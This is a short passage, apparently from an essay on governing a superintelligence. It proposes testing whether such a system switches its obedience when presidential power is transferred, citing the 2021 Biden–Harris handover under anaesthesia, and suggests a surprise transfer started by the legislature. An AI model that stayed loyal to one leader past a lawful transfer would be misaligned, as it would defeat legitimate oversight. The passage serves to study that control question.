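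A country could test its answer to the first question before it needed to rely on it. In November 2021, President Biden had a medical procedure under anaesthetic and transferred his powers to Vice President Kamala Harris for 85 minutes. If the president commanded a superintelligence, a similar transfer would show whether the system stopped obeying the president and started obeying someone else. But Biden started that transfer himself, which a leader who refuses to leave would not do. A better test would let the legislature start the transfer without warning the president.
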